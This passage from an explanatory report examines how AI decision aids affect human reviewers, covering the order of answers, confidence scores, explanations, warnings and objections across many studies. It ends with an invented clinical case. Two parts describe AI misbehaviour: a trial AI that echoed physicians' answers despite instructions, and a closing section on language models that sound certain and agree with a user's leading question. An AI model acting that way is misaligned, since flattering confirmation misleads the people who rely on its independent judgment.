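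Advice on request works only if people know when they need it. A radiologist who is fairly sure that a tumour is a blood vessel may not ask. If she requests the advice on every film before looking, she again sees the aid's answer first. A delay can also fail, because she may spend it looking at something else. Delays also take time, and the reviewer with 1,000 requests a day had 29 seconds for each. A 30-second delay on every request would use up her whole day.

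### The experiment that made cognitive forcing prominent

Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to make themselves think before deciding. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers. The workers saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements. On a quarter of the meals, it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

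Some workers saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Three other designs used cognitive forcing: workers had to request the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then revise. A further group had no AI. The table gives the share of meals on which workers chose the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
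| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

With cognitive forcing, workers followed the AI's wrong suggestions 48% of the time, compared with 64% when they saw the suggestions immediately. But they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than workers without an AI, and their accuracy over all meals did not improve significantly.

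The reason, judging by the last row, seems to be that workers in the forcing designs got less benefit from the AI's correct suggestions, and *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gives the same interpretation. On these rough figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by five when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. A hospital whose AI is wrong much less often could lose accuracy overall by using forcing, though it might accept that loss to prevent a few dangerous errors.

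*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the way an AI's advice was presented changed how often people agreed with it, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

Users also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the immediate designs. Average trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower for the forcing designs, but chance could explain those differences. Across the experiment, people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that picks a design by asking staff which they prefer may therefore end up with the less safe one.

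Buçinca and colleagues also divided the workers by *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. An answer was fully correct if the worker removed the right ingredient and chose the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among workers with a high need for cognition. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. On the easier measure in the table, however, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26% respectively. The unequal benefit is therefore less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. Workers with a high need for cognition also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the immediate ones, while the others rated them about the same.

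The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first is better than waiting or asking. Its participants were also laypeople with little at stake. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later experiment on psychiatric violence risk, with 373 participants, in which three forcing procedures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

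### Heart sounds and a failing aid

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether answering first helps when an aid gradually stops working. Forty-eight participants classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then edited its recommendations so its accuracy fell from block to block. Half the participants saw each recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could listen again and revise.

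| Block | AI's accuracy | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | Above the AI's, below unassisted accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | Above the AI's, below unassisted accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 58% (AI first 65%, person first 52%) |

The unassisted accuracy comes from the first answers of the group that answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and it did not change significantly over the four blocks. The participants were less accurate than the AI while it worked well, and less accurate than people working without it once it deteriorated. They therefore missed, at different times, both of the goals an organisation might set for a human check.

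Cognitive forcing did not help. The groups' accuracy over the whole session did not differ significantly. In the last block, the group that answered before seeing the machine's answer did worse by 12.5 percentage points. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads shows that chance could explain a gap of that size in a single block, although the gap between the groups changed by a statistically significant amount over the four blocks. This is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from forcing in this task, and weaker evidence that it does harm.

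The last block also shows how answering first can fail. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so it contradicted every correct first answer and confirmed every wrong one. Participants' final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so they must have changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable. Ten of these had seen the AI's recommendation first and eight had answered first, so comparing their own answers with the AI's did not make people more likely to notice.

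Participants who answered first also grew less sure of their own initial answers, even though those answers were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's reported accuracy led participants to question themselves instead of the AI. A failing aid may therefore create unjustified self-doubt as well as false confidence. But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so tiredness or repeated practice may explain part of the drop in confidence. Participants also rated their confidence in words on a five-point scale, not as probabilities that could be compared directly with their accuracy, so they may have started out too sure of themselves.

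Participants were reasonable to doubt themselves after a single disagreement, given what they had heard. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the physician should think the AI is six times as likely to be right (0.96 × 0.20 compared with 0.04 × 0.80). But the physician should expect to disagree with the AI in only about two cases in ten, whereas an AI that was always wrong would disagree with this physician in about eight. A hospital that records physicians' first answers could notice such frequent disagreement even if no physician does. This is a reason to collect first answers even where doing so doesn't improve decisions.

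The paper calls all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians still in training, and 11 were experienced physicians. Experience did not change the main results, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect. The participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information.

In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. They meant this as an extra sign of malfunction, but it makes the block harder to interpret, because participants may have reacted to the mismatch as well as to the AI's errors. The mismatch can't fully explain the poor final answers, because the group that answered first had the same mismatched material when it gave its first answers, and those were more accurate.

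### When the AI is better than the physician

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using an AI that usually gave good advice. Seventy US physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the system with the case, and then revised them. In both groups, the AI could also summarize where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis.

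| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Person first | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which matches its median score. The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first. The AI-first group did better by a statistically significant 8.9 points on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient.

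Physicians who answered first and then consulted the AI still raised their scores for these decisions more often (52 cases) than they lowered them (12 cases). Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look, because the scores without AI were for the same physicians' first answers.

The AI's second opinion in the trial was also apparently influenced by the physician's answer, even though the researchers had told the AI to disregard it. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had answered first. An AI influenced in this way is more likely to confirm a physician's wrong answer. A system can avoid this by producing and storing its answer before it receives the physician's.

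Nearly all participants agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. The trial did not test whether their confidence matched their accuracy. It also included no planted errors, and its cases suited a language model because each was a complete written summary. The trial therefore shows that seeing a good AI's answer first can be harmless or even useful, but it provides little evidence about the effect of an AI that has begun to fail.

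### Two independent readings

A hospital can also keep the aid's answer from the reader altogether. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with ordinary AI advice in 10 existing datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopy and recognising faked videos. A person and an AI judged each case separately, and their answer stood if they agreed. If they disagreed, a second person's independent judgment decided. This method was more accurate than ordinary advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

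The advantage came from disagreements in which the AI was right. People who had already made a judgment adopted the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time, while the second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who had been right at first kept their answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, probably because cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too.

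Suppose these rates apply to the earlier example, in which a person is right 80% of the time, an aid is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. A person who sees the aid's answer and can revise their own would be right in about 845 of 1,000 cases. If a second person settles disagreements, that rises to about 885. The aid alone would be right in 900, so adding the second person improves the human check but still leaves it less accurate than the aid.

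Independent readings also have a serious weakness as a safety check. When the AI was wrong, they were about 12 points less accurate than readings by people with ordinary advice. They were more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. By a rough calculation, ordinary advice would have been safer if accepting one of the AI's errors did more than three times the harm of rejecting one of its correct answers. Also, when the first reader and the AI make the same error, no one checks the case again.

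The method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. In the datasets that allowed the comparison, a second person from the least accurate third made results one to three points worse than ordinary advice, while one from the most accurate third made them about six to 17 points better. The method did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of Berger and colleagues' 16 comparisons. All three came from a task in which people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews and were right only 51% of the time, so a second person was little better than chance.

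The researchers simulated this arrangement by combining judgments that people had already made, so none of the second readers knew that a case was in dispute. A radiologist who receives only disputed films might examine them more carefully, or might guess that the aid has flagged something and start from that assumption.

An organisation can also ask people for only part of a judgment. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on questions about which an AI was unsure. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This gap did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers.

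### The competence shadow

Safety engineers list the ways a machine could hurt someone, and an unfinished list can look complete. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that an engineer who starts from an AI's draft will overlook hazards that the draft omits. For example, an AI might list a care robot's mechanical failures but not what could happen if a person with dementia ignored the robot's warning signal. The engineer adopts the draft's categories, spends most of the time checking the hazards it lists, and doubts any that it doesn't. Managers who see how quickly the AI works may also shorten the schedule.

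Siddique multiplies these effects. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of hazards and the AI finds 65%. Suppose also that the AI's draft narrows the engineer's thinking to 80% of the possible hazards, leaves 30% of the effort for new ones and causes 30% of new findings to be dropped, and that the engineer has 40% less time. The engineer then keeps about 10% of their ability to find what the AI missed (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6). Together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or about 68% of hazards, fewer than the 85% the engineer would have found alone.

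| Arrangement | Hazards found in Siddique's example |
|---|---|
| Engineer reviews the AI's draft | 68% |
| AI helps only with formatting and similar work | 84% |
| Engineer alone | 85% |
| Three engineers and the AI work independently, then merge their lists | 88% |
| Engineer works first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the comparison favours some arrangements because Siddique assumes that the reviewing engineer loses 40% of the available time while the engineer who works first loses none. If both lose 40%, the last figure falls from 90% to about 67%, slightly below the first. If neither loses any time, the figures are 70% and 90%. The model therefore supports working first only if managers protect the time for it.

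Siddique also calculates how good the AI must be for the first arrangement to match the engineer working alone. The paper gives 74%, but its formula gives about 84%, so the example is even less favourable to AI drafts than Siddique states. But the model leaves out false alarms, so adding a hazard to a list never lowers the list's score, whereas a radiologist with two conflicting readings has to choose one.

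### Choosing an order

This difference in tasks partly explains the conflicting results. If people can merge two lists, working first preserves ideas that the aid would have missed. If they must choose between two answers, the benefit depends on whether they choose well, and the people in most of these experiments often didn't. The quality of the aid also matters. Everett and colleagues' AI outscored the physicians, who therefore had little to lose by seeing its answer first, while the heart-sound AI ended up wrong every time.

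The effect of delaying the AI's answer also depends on whether people would otherwise skip the evidence. In the meal experiment, workers could copy a suggestion without studying the picture, and cognitive forcing made that less likely. In the heart-sound trial, both groups had to classify a recording they could replay repeatedly, so answering first may not have made participants examine it much more closely. Answering first also could not help them decide whether to trust their own answer or the AI's when the two differed.

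Seeing the aid's output first suits tasks where tests have shown that the aid is more accurate than the people using it and where someone else watches for signs that it is failing. It also suits aids that supply facts people lack. In *It Depends on the Timing*, an online experiment on product development, teams made better decisions when a chatbot shared critical information in the first half of their discussion rather than the second. Seeing the output first is a poor choice for a check meant to find what the aid missed.

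It is better for the person to answer before seeing the aid's answer when they are skilled, have evidence that the aid lacks, and have enough time to use that evidence. The aid should produce its answer without seeing the person's. Most people stop looking once the aid agrees with them, so the organisation should also have someone re-examine a sample of the cases where the two agree.

Advice on request is most useful for questions that people know they can't answer, such as those about a rare drug interaction. It offers little protection against oversights, because people don't ask about a tumour they haven't noticed. Delaying the machine's answer makes sense only when decisions are few and the person has something to examine in the meantime. Having the person record an answer first usually works better than a delay, because it leaves evidence that they reached one.

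Independent readings are worth doing when mistakes are serious, the second reader is at least as good as the first, and people and the aid tend to make different errors. The hospital also needs enough second readers for the busiest day. If disputed films accumulate, the person who settles them will soon have as little time for each as the reviewer with 1,000 requests.

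## Choosing what the machine shows: confidence, reasons and objections

After deciding when a reviewer sees the aid's answer, an organisation has to decide what to display beside it. The radiologist's aid could show "no finding" alone, or with a confidence score, an explanation, a warning or some evidence against that answer. Designers add these things to help her follow the aid when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In several experiments, the additions made people more willing to accept the aid's answer whether it was right or wrong.

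### What a bare answer does

Showing people an answer changes how they decide, even without a confidence score or a reason. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants questions on which an AI gave wrong advice. With the advice available, participants almost stopped answering "I don't know", whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared automatically. They were right about a third as often as they were without the AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made them follow the AI less and admit ignorance more, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than they did without the AI.

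The researchers chose questions that would mislead the AI, so we should not expect the same loss of accuracy from an aid that is usually right. The disappearance of "I don't know" answers is a more general worry, because a reviewer who admits doubt can pass the case to a colleague. A designer could make the aid withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, but would need a score that identifies them.

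### Confidence scores

A confidence score is an aid's estimate of its chance of being right on a particular case. The aid is *calibrated* if its scores match its results, so about 80 of 100 answers marked 80% are right. The experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) simulate a calibrated assistant by drawing a score between 50% and 95%, then making the answer right with that probability. For an overconfident assistant, they draw a second, lower number and use that as the real probability, so only about 70 of 100 answers marked 80% are right.

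Confidence scores need to be calibrated, but they also need to separate answers that are likely to be right from those that are less likely to be. An aid that is right on 80% of films could give every film a confidence score of 80% and be perfectly calibrated, but the radiologist would learn nothing about which films to read again.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that copying it would not be the best strategy. They corrected the AI's confidence scores on the reviews, because a neural network's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy. The AI misjudged eight of the 50 beer reviews, and seven of those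 were among the 25 with the lowest corrected scores.

On those figures, the AI was right on 96% of the high-scoring reviews and 72% of the low-scoring ones, or 84% overall. A person using the AI could accept its answers on the high-scoring reviews and judge the rest herself. If she is right on 85% of the rest, her overall accuracy is 90.5%. But if those reviews are difficult for her too and she is right on only 65%, her overall accuracy is 80.5%, lower than the 84% she would get by copying the AI. A calibrated score therefore helps only a person who can do better than the AI on the low-scoring cases.

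In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, workers who saw the AI's answer with its confidence score were right on 89% of the beer reviews, compared with 82% for unaided workers. They also beat both the AI and unaided workers on the other two tasks. No group saw the answers without scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the scores. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while detailed explanations hardly changed how much they relied on it.

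Professionals may still combine a score with their own judgment incorrectly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although information about the patient's background did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

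This second mistake can produce a lot of false confidence. Suppose a radiologist thinks a tumour is 80% likely and the AI also displays 80%. If tumours and harmless shadows are equally common and the two judgments rest on independent evidence, she should multiply her odds of 4 to 1 by the AI's 4 to 1, which gives 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the AI used exactly the same features of the film as she did, its score adds nothing and she should stay at 80%. If she multiplies the odds anyway, she will be 14 points too confident, even if both scores are perfectly calibrated.

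People also seldom notice when an AI's confidence scores are wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants with an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Participants in this group relied on the AI wrongly 41% of the time, compared with 28% for those with a well-calibrated AI. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for the well-calibrated group. An organisation that displays scores therefore has to compare them with how often the AI is right on the organisation's own cases, rather than rely on users to notice that the scores are too high.

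*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that a person's own confidence tends to move towards the aid's. This makes some people better calibrated and others worse. If someone is 85% sure but right only 70% of the time, seeing a score of 65% helps by lowering their confidence, while a score of 95% makes them more overconfident. Even an accurate score can do this, because the aid may be right more often than the person.

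However, high confidence scores do not always persuade people. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly rejected an AI's judgments when it was highly confident that someone was lying. In the question-answering experiment of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and the effect of confidence depended heavily on the quality of the explanation beside it. Designers therefore need to test a score together with everything else on the screen.

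### One figure for the aid's accuracy

Manufacturers often give a single accuracy figure instead of a score for each case, and that figure can correct a mistaken expectation of the AI's accuracy. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians who were supposed to calibrate their trust estimated the AI's accuracy at about 30% above its actual level, and their diagnoses were no more accurate than those of other physicians. Nothing in the study would have shown them that they trusted the AI too much.

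In a lie-detection experiment reported in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people who did not know an AI's accuracy switched to its answer more often if they expected it to be accurate. Disclosing the accuracy of a good AI changed little, because people already expected it to be good. Disclosure should therefore matter most when an AI is worse than its users assume, as with the experiment's poor AI, which was right only 20% of the time.

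An average can also hide the cases that need the most care. For example, an aid that is right on 98% of 900 adults' films and 78% of 100 children's films is right on 96% overall. A radiologist who has only the overall figure will trust the aid too much on children's films, where it is wrong more than once in five. Separate figures for adults and children would be more useful to her than a more precise average.

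The average can go out of date as well. A person who still believes an outdated figure will blame themselves for disagreements caused by the aid's errors. This may be why participants in the heart-sound trial grew less sure of their own answers as the AI deteriorated, but every participant had the figure, so the trial can't confirm this explanation.

People can fail to notice that an aid has got worse even when they see only its answers. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 participants classify images with help from a mock AI whose advice got worse during part of the experiment. The participants saw no confidence scores or explanations, yet they reported more trust in the AI after the decline. Removing an outdated figure from the screen is therefore unlikely to be enough. A hospital could replace it with the aid's recent accuracy on the hospital's own patients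 and the date of the last check.

The same figure also affects different users differently. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the paper on Horowitz and Kahn's national-security experiment, reports how often people switched to an AI's answer after reading a description of the system's reliability. Those who had done best in the practice rounds switched about 20% of the time when the system was described as highly reliable and 16% when it was described as less reliable. Those who had done badly switched about equally often with either description. Perhaps they relied on the AI because they had no good answer of their own, in which case a better description would not have helped them.

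### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let a person judge whether the aid reached its answer for good reasons. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in earlier studies which reported that explanations improved decisions, the AI alone was more accurate than people using it. Anything that made people copy the AI, even an unhelpful explanation, would have raised their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good.

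On those tasks, adding explanations to the confidence score did not measurably improve workers' accuracy. For the beer reviews, the AI highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer. Workers who saw the highlights were right on 88% of reviews, compared with 89% for those who saw only the score. The overall difference was small because explanations led workers to accept the AI's answer more often whether it was right or wrong. This raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

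The book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5% on the reviews the AI misjudged. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so the AI's mistakes were easy to see, and workers may have learned to rely on it less. Even good explanations may matter less than whether the person could have recognised the error without them.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, offers a more general account. Accepting the aid's answer takes no effort, while checking it takes some. An explanation should reduce blind acceptance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch. The researchers tested this with mazes in five studies with 731 online workers. An AI that was right 80% of the time named one of four exits, and for some workers it also highlighted a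 path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, workers who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate. Solving such a maze takes a long search, but checking whether a drawn path crosses a wall takes much less effort. When the AI gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"), which were laborious to check, workers accepted wrong answers about as often as those given no explanation.

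Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried making the errors obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. Workers who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers, but there were only 15 of them, and the colour practically showed them which answers were wrong. Workers also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Beck and colleagues' bonus had no clear effect, perhaps because only the most accurate tenth of participants could win it.

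The mazes were a favourable test because a wrong answer always came with a visibly wrong path. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that few real explanations expose a wrong answer this way. Most show which features influenced the aid, such as the words it weighted most heavily, and a person can understand those without learning whether the answer is right. The paper names one exception, in which an aid answers a factual question and shows the passage from a trusted source that contains the answer.

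The radiologist's case is harder. She can look at a shadow that the aid has boxed, but "no finding" gives her nothing specific to check, and a coloured map of the areas that influenced the aid can't prove that the lung is clear. A better display might put last year's film next to the current one. That would make the check that she skipped almost effortless, although it wouldn't explain how the aid works. This is an extrapolation from mazes to X-rays, so a hospital would have to test it.

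Recent studies mostly support caution about explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants' average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when an explanation followed the AI's prediction, but their accuracy did not improve further. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with hospital clinicians, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm done by a biased model. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study led by Jiyoung Song, in which ten readers of medical images adopted more of a language model's correct advice when its rationales were better written. Song's team warned that such rationales may also lead readers to accept wrong advice, but thought that expertise might offer some protection.

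In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied how an explanation might cause negative consultations. Two hundred online participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that the researchers had altered to be right only half the time. For 102 participants, the AI also showed how the car's features had influenced its estimate. On average, a participant gave up about one right answer for a wrong one and corrected 0.6 wrong answers, so the AI's advice made participants less accurate overall.

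Participants who found the AI transparent also tended to think it competent and to hold it responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more negative consultations. In the statistical model, transparency had a direct effect of −0.26 on negative consultations and an indirect effect of +0.43 through those two attitudes, for a total effect of +0.17. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can cause automation bias by making an AI seem competent and responsible, even though understanding its reasoning helps people resist its mistakes.

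The data support this less firmly than the paper's abstract suggests. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, so participants who had followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify doing so. The correlation between receiving an explanation and making negative consultations was only 0.105, which chance could explain in a sample of 200. Transparency also had almost the same overall association with corrected answers (0.174) as with negative consultations (0.173). The experiment is reasonable evidence that explanations don't teach people when to trust an AI, but only weak evidence that they make decisions worse.

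### Warnings

A general warning reminds people that the aid can be wrong without showing them where. Peters and Scharlau told some participants to remain sceptical and review every piece of advice, and gave others neutral instructions. The sceptical instruction made performance worse, and trust changed the same way in both groups. A person who takes such a warning seriously has to doubt every answer, including the correct ones. The permanent notice under a chatbot's text box, warning that the chatbot can make mistakes, has the same weakness.

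The wording of an AI's error rate may make some difference. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments, set in a medical context, on whether warnings could keep people from adopting an AI's biases. One experiment presented the same error rate either as the AI's accuracy or as its risk of error, and emphasising the risk worked better. "Wrong on one patient in 25" makes the failures easier to imagine than the equivalent "96% accurate", although it still doesn't identify the patient.

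A warning about a particular case can do that. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) tested one in the team's second randomised trial. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases, the same proportion as in their earlier trial.

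Physicians in the control group saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them a realistic expectation, and a rating with a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. According to the trial's abstract, the group shown the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

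This is the most promising result for any of these displays with physicians, but the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show whether either would have worked alone. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because only the light varied from case to case. The interval is also wide enough that the benefit could be too small to justify the extra equipment. If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points.

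The high error rate also made the light look more useful than it would be on an ordinary ward. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones:

| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Half are wrong | 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights on wrong recommendations | 400 | 16 |
| Red lights on right recommendations | 50 | 98 |
| Share of red lights that are justified | 89% | 14% |

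With the lower error rate, six out of seven red lights would be false alarms, and physicians might soon ignore them. A green light could reassure a physician about one of the four wrong recommendations that don't get a red light. The hospital would need to know how the light performs on its own cases before choosing the threshold for red.

The three models may also be worse at catching ChatGPT's own mistakes than planted ones. The researchers wrote the planted errors into ChatGPT's answers, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. But models trained on text similar to ChatGPT's may make the same mistakes it does. If they do, the physician will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

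### Objections

A display can also show arguments against the aid's answer. Research on confirmation bias that predates AI aids gives this idea some support. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had people with firm views on the death penalty evaluate studies of whether it deters murder. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help, but people evaluated the evidence less one-sidedly when they had to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction.

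This may also explain why Peters and Scharlau's sceptical instruction failed. People told to "be critical" still have to decide what to criticise, and they may believe they are already being critical. Asking the radiologist "What would you expect to see if this were a tumour?" gives her something definite to look for. It also makes her consider how well the evidence fits a tumour, the half of the likelihood ratio that she ignored when she took the shadow for a vessel.

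Bansal and colleagues built objections into the display. One version highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer and, in another colour, the words that supported the opposite answer. An adaptive version highlighted the opposing words only when the AI's confidence was below its median. For example, when the AI wrongly classed a book review as positive with 62.7% confidence, the display highlighted a negative sentence as well as a positive one, which gave a reader who might have stopped at the praise a reason to read on.

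The adaptive objections reduced agreement with the AI when its confidence was low, as intended. But accuracy did not improve significantly over showing the score alone, even when a person rather than the AI chose the highlighted phrases. A worker who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one. The adaptive version also gave no objection where people most needed one, on the only review of the 50 that the AI got wrong with high confidence.

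For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a plausible argument for each wrong option. This shows that any display that argues both sides can lead people to reject a correct answer because the objection to it is well written. Evidence that people can check is safer than an argument they can judge only by how convincing it seems. For example, telling the radiologist that the shadow is absent from last year's film would help more than a fluent paragraph on why small tumours are easy to miss.

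Staff preferences are again a poor guide to choosing a display. For the beer reviews, 70% of workers found the AI's assistance useful when it came with adaptive explanations that a person had prepared, compared with 57% for the confidence score alone, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Workers found the version that always showed both sides less useful than the other explanations, so staff may complain in surveys about the display that makes them think most.

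Matschak and colleagues propose, but did not test, a different kind of objection, in which the system asks people to justify switching from their first answer to the AI's. This could prevent some negative consultations, but not false confirmation, because the person doesn't switch. To catch those errors, the display would have to show an objection when the person and the AI agree. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment did not record an answer before seeing the AI's, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would work.

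If an objection appeared every time a reviewer agreed with the aid, reviewers would probably learn to click past it. An organisation could limit objections to cases where the aid's confidence score is low or an error could be serious, and link each objection to evidence that the reviewer can open immediately. It should also show objections in some randomly chosen cases, because the aid can be wrong even when its confidence score is high.

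The table compares the displays:

| Display | Intended effect | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score for each case | Direct effort to doubtful cases | Bansal and colleagues: people with the AI and its score beat both the AI and unaided people on three tasks | Few people notice scores that are too high, and a low score doesn't help someone who can't solve the case |
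| Average accuracy | Correct expectations of the aid | *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*: without the figure, people rely on the accuracy they expect | Hides weak groups of cases and goes out of date |
| Explanation | Make the answer easier to check | Vasconcelos and colleagues: people accepted fewer wrong answers in large mazes | Makes people accept wrong answers when they can't easily check them |
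| General warning | Keep people alert to errors | Vicente and Matute: stressing the risk of error worked better than stating accuracy | An instruction to stay sceptical made performance worse for Peters and Scharlau |
| Warning about a particular case | Identify advice that is likely to be wrong | Qazi and colleagues: 7.6 points higher, with two cues tested together | Mostly false alarms when errors are rare, and silence when the models share an error |
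| Evidence for the alternative | Make people consider that the aid is wrong | Bansal and colleagues: less agreement with low-confidence answers | No significant gain in accuracy, and it can argue people out of a right answer |

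## Using language models that sound certain and agree with the user

The radiologist's aid displays its answer, confidence score and explanation as separate items, so a designer can change each one. A conversational language model such as ChatGPT combines them in a few fluent paragraphs. How certain the wording sounds may not match how likely the answer is to be right. The model also answers whatever question the user types, so a user who already has a theory can include it in the question and get an answer that repeats it with supporting reasons.

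### One conversation, asked two ways

In an invented case, a family doctor sees a 45-year-old man with sharp chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in. He has been coughing for a week, and one calf is swollen. The doctor suspects a strained muscle. She tells a language model that he has chest pain after a week of coughing and asks, "Could this be a strained chest muscle?" The model replies that it could, because coughing often strains the muscles between the ribs and a deep breath makes such pain worse. She asks what else would support the diagnosis, and the model suggests checking whether the chest wall is tender. She finds that it is and sends him home with painkillers.

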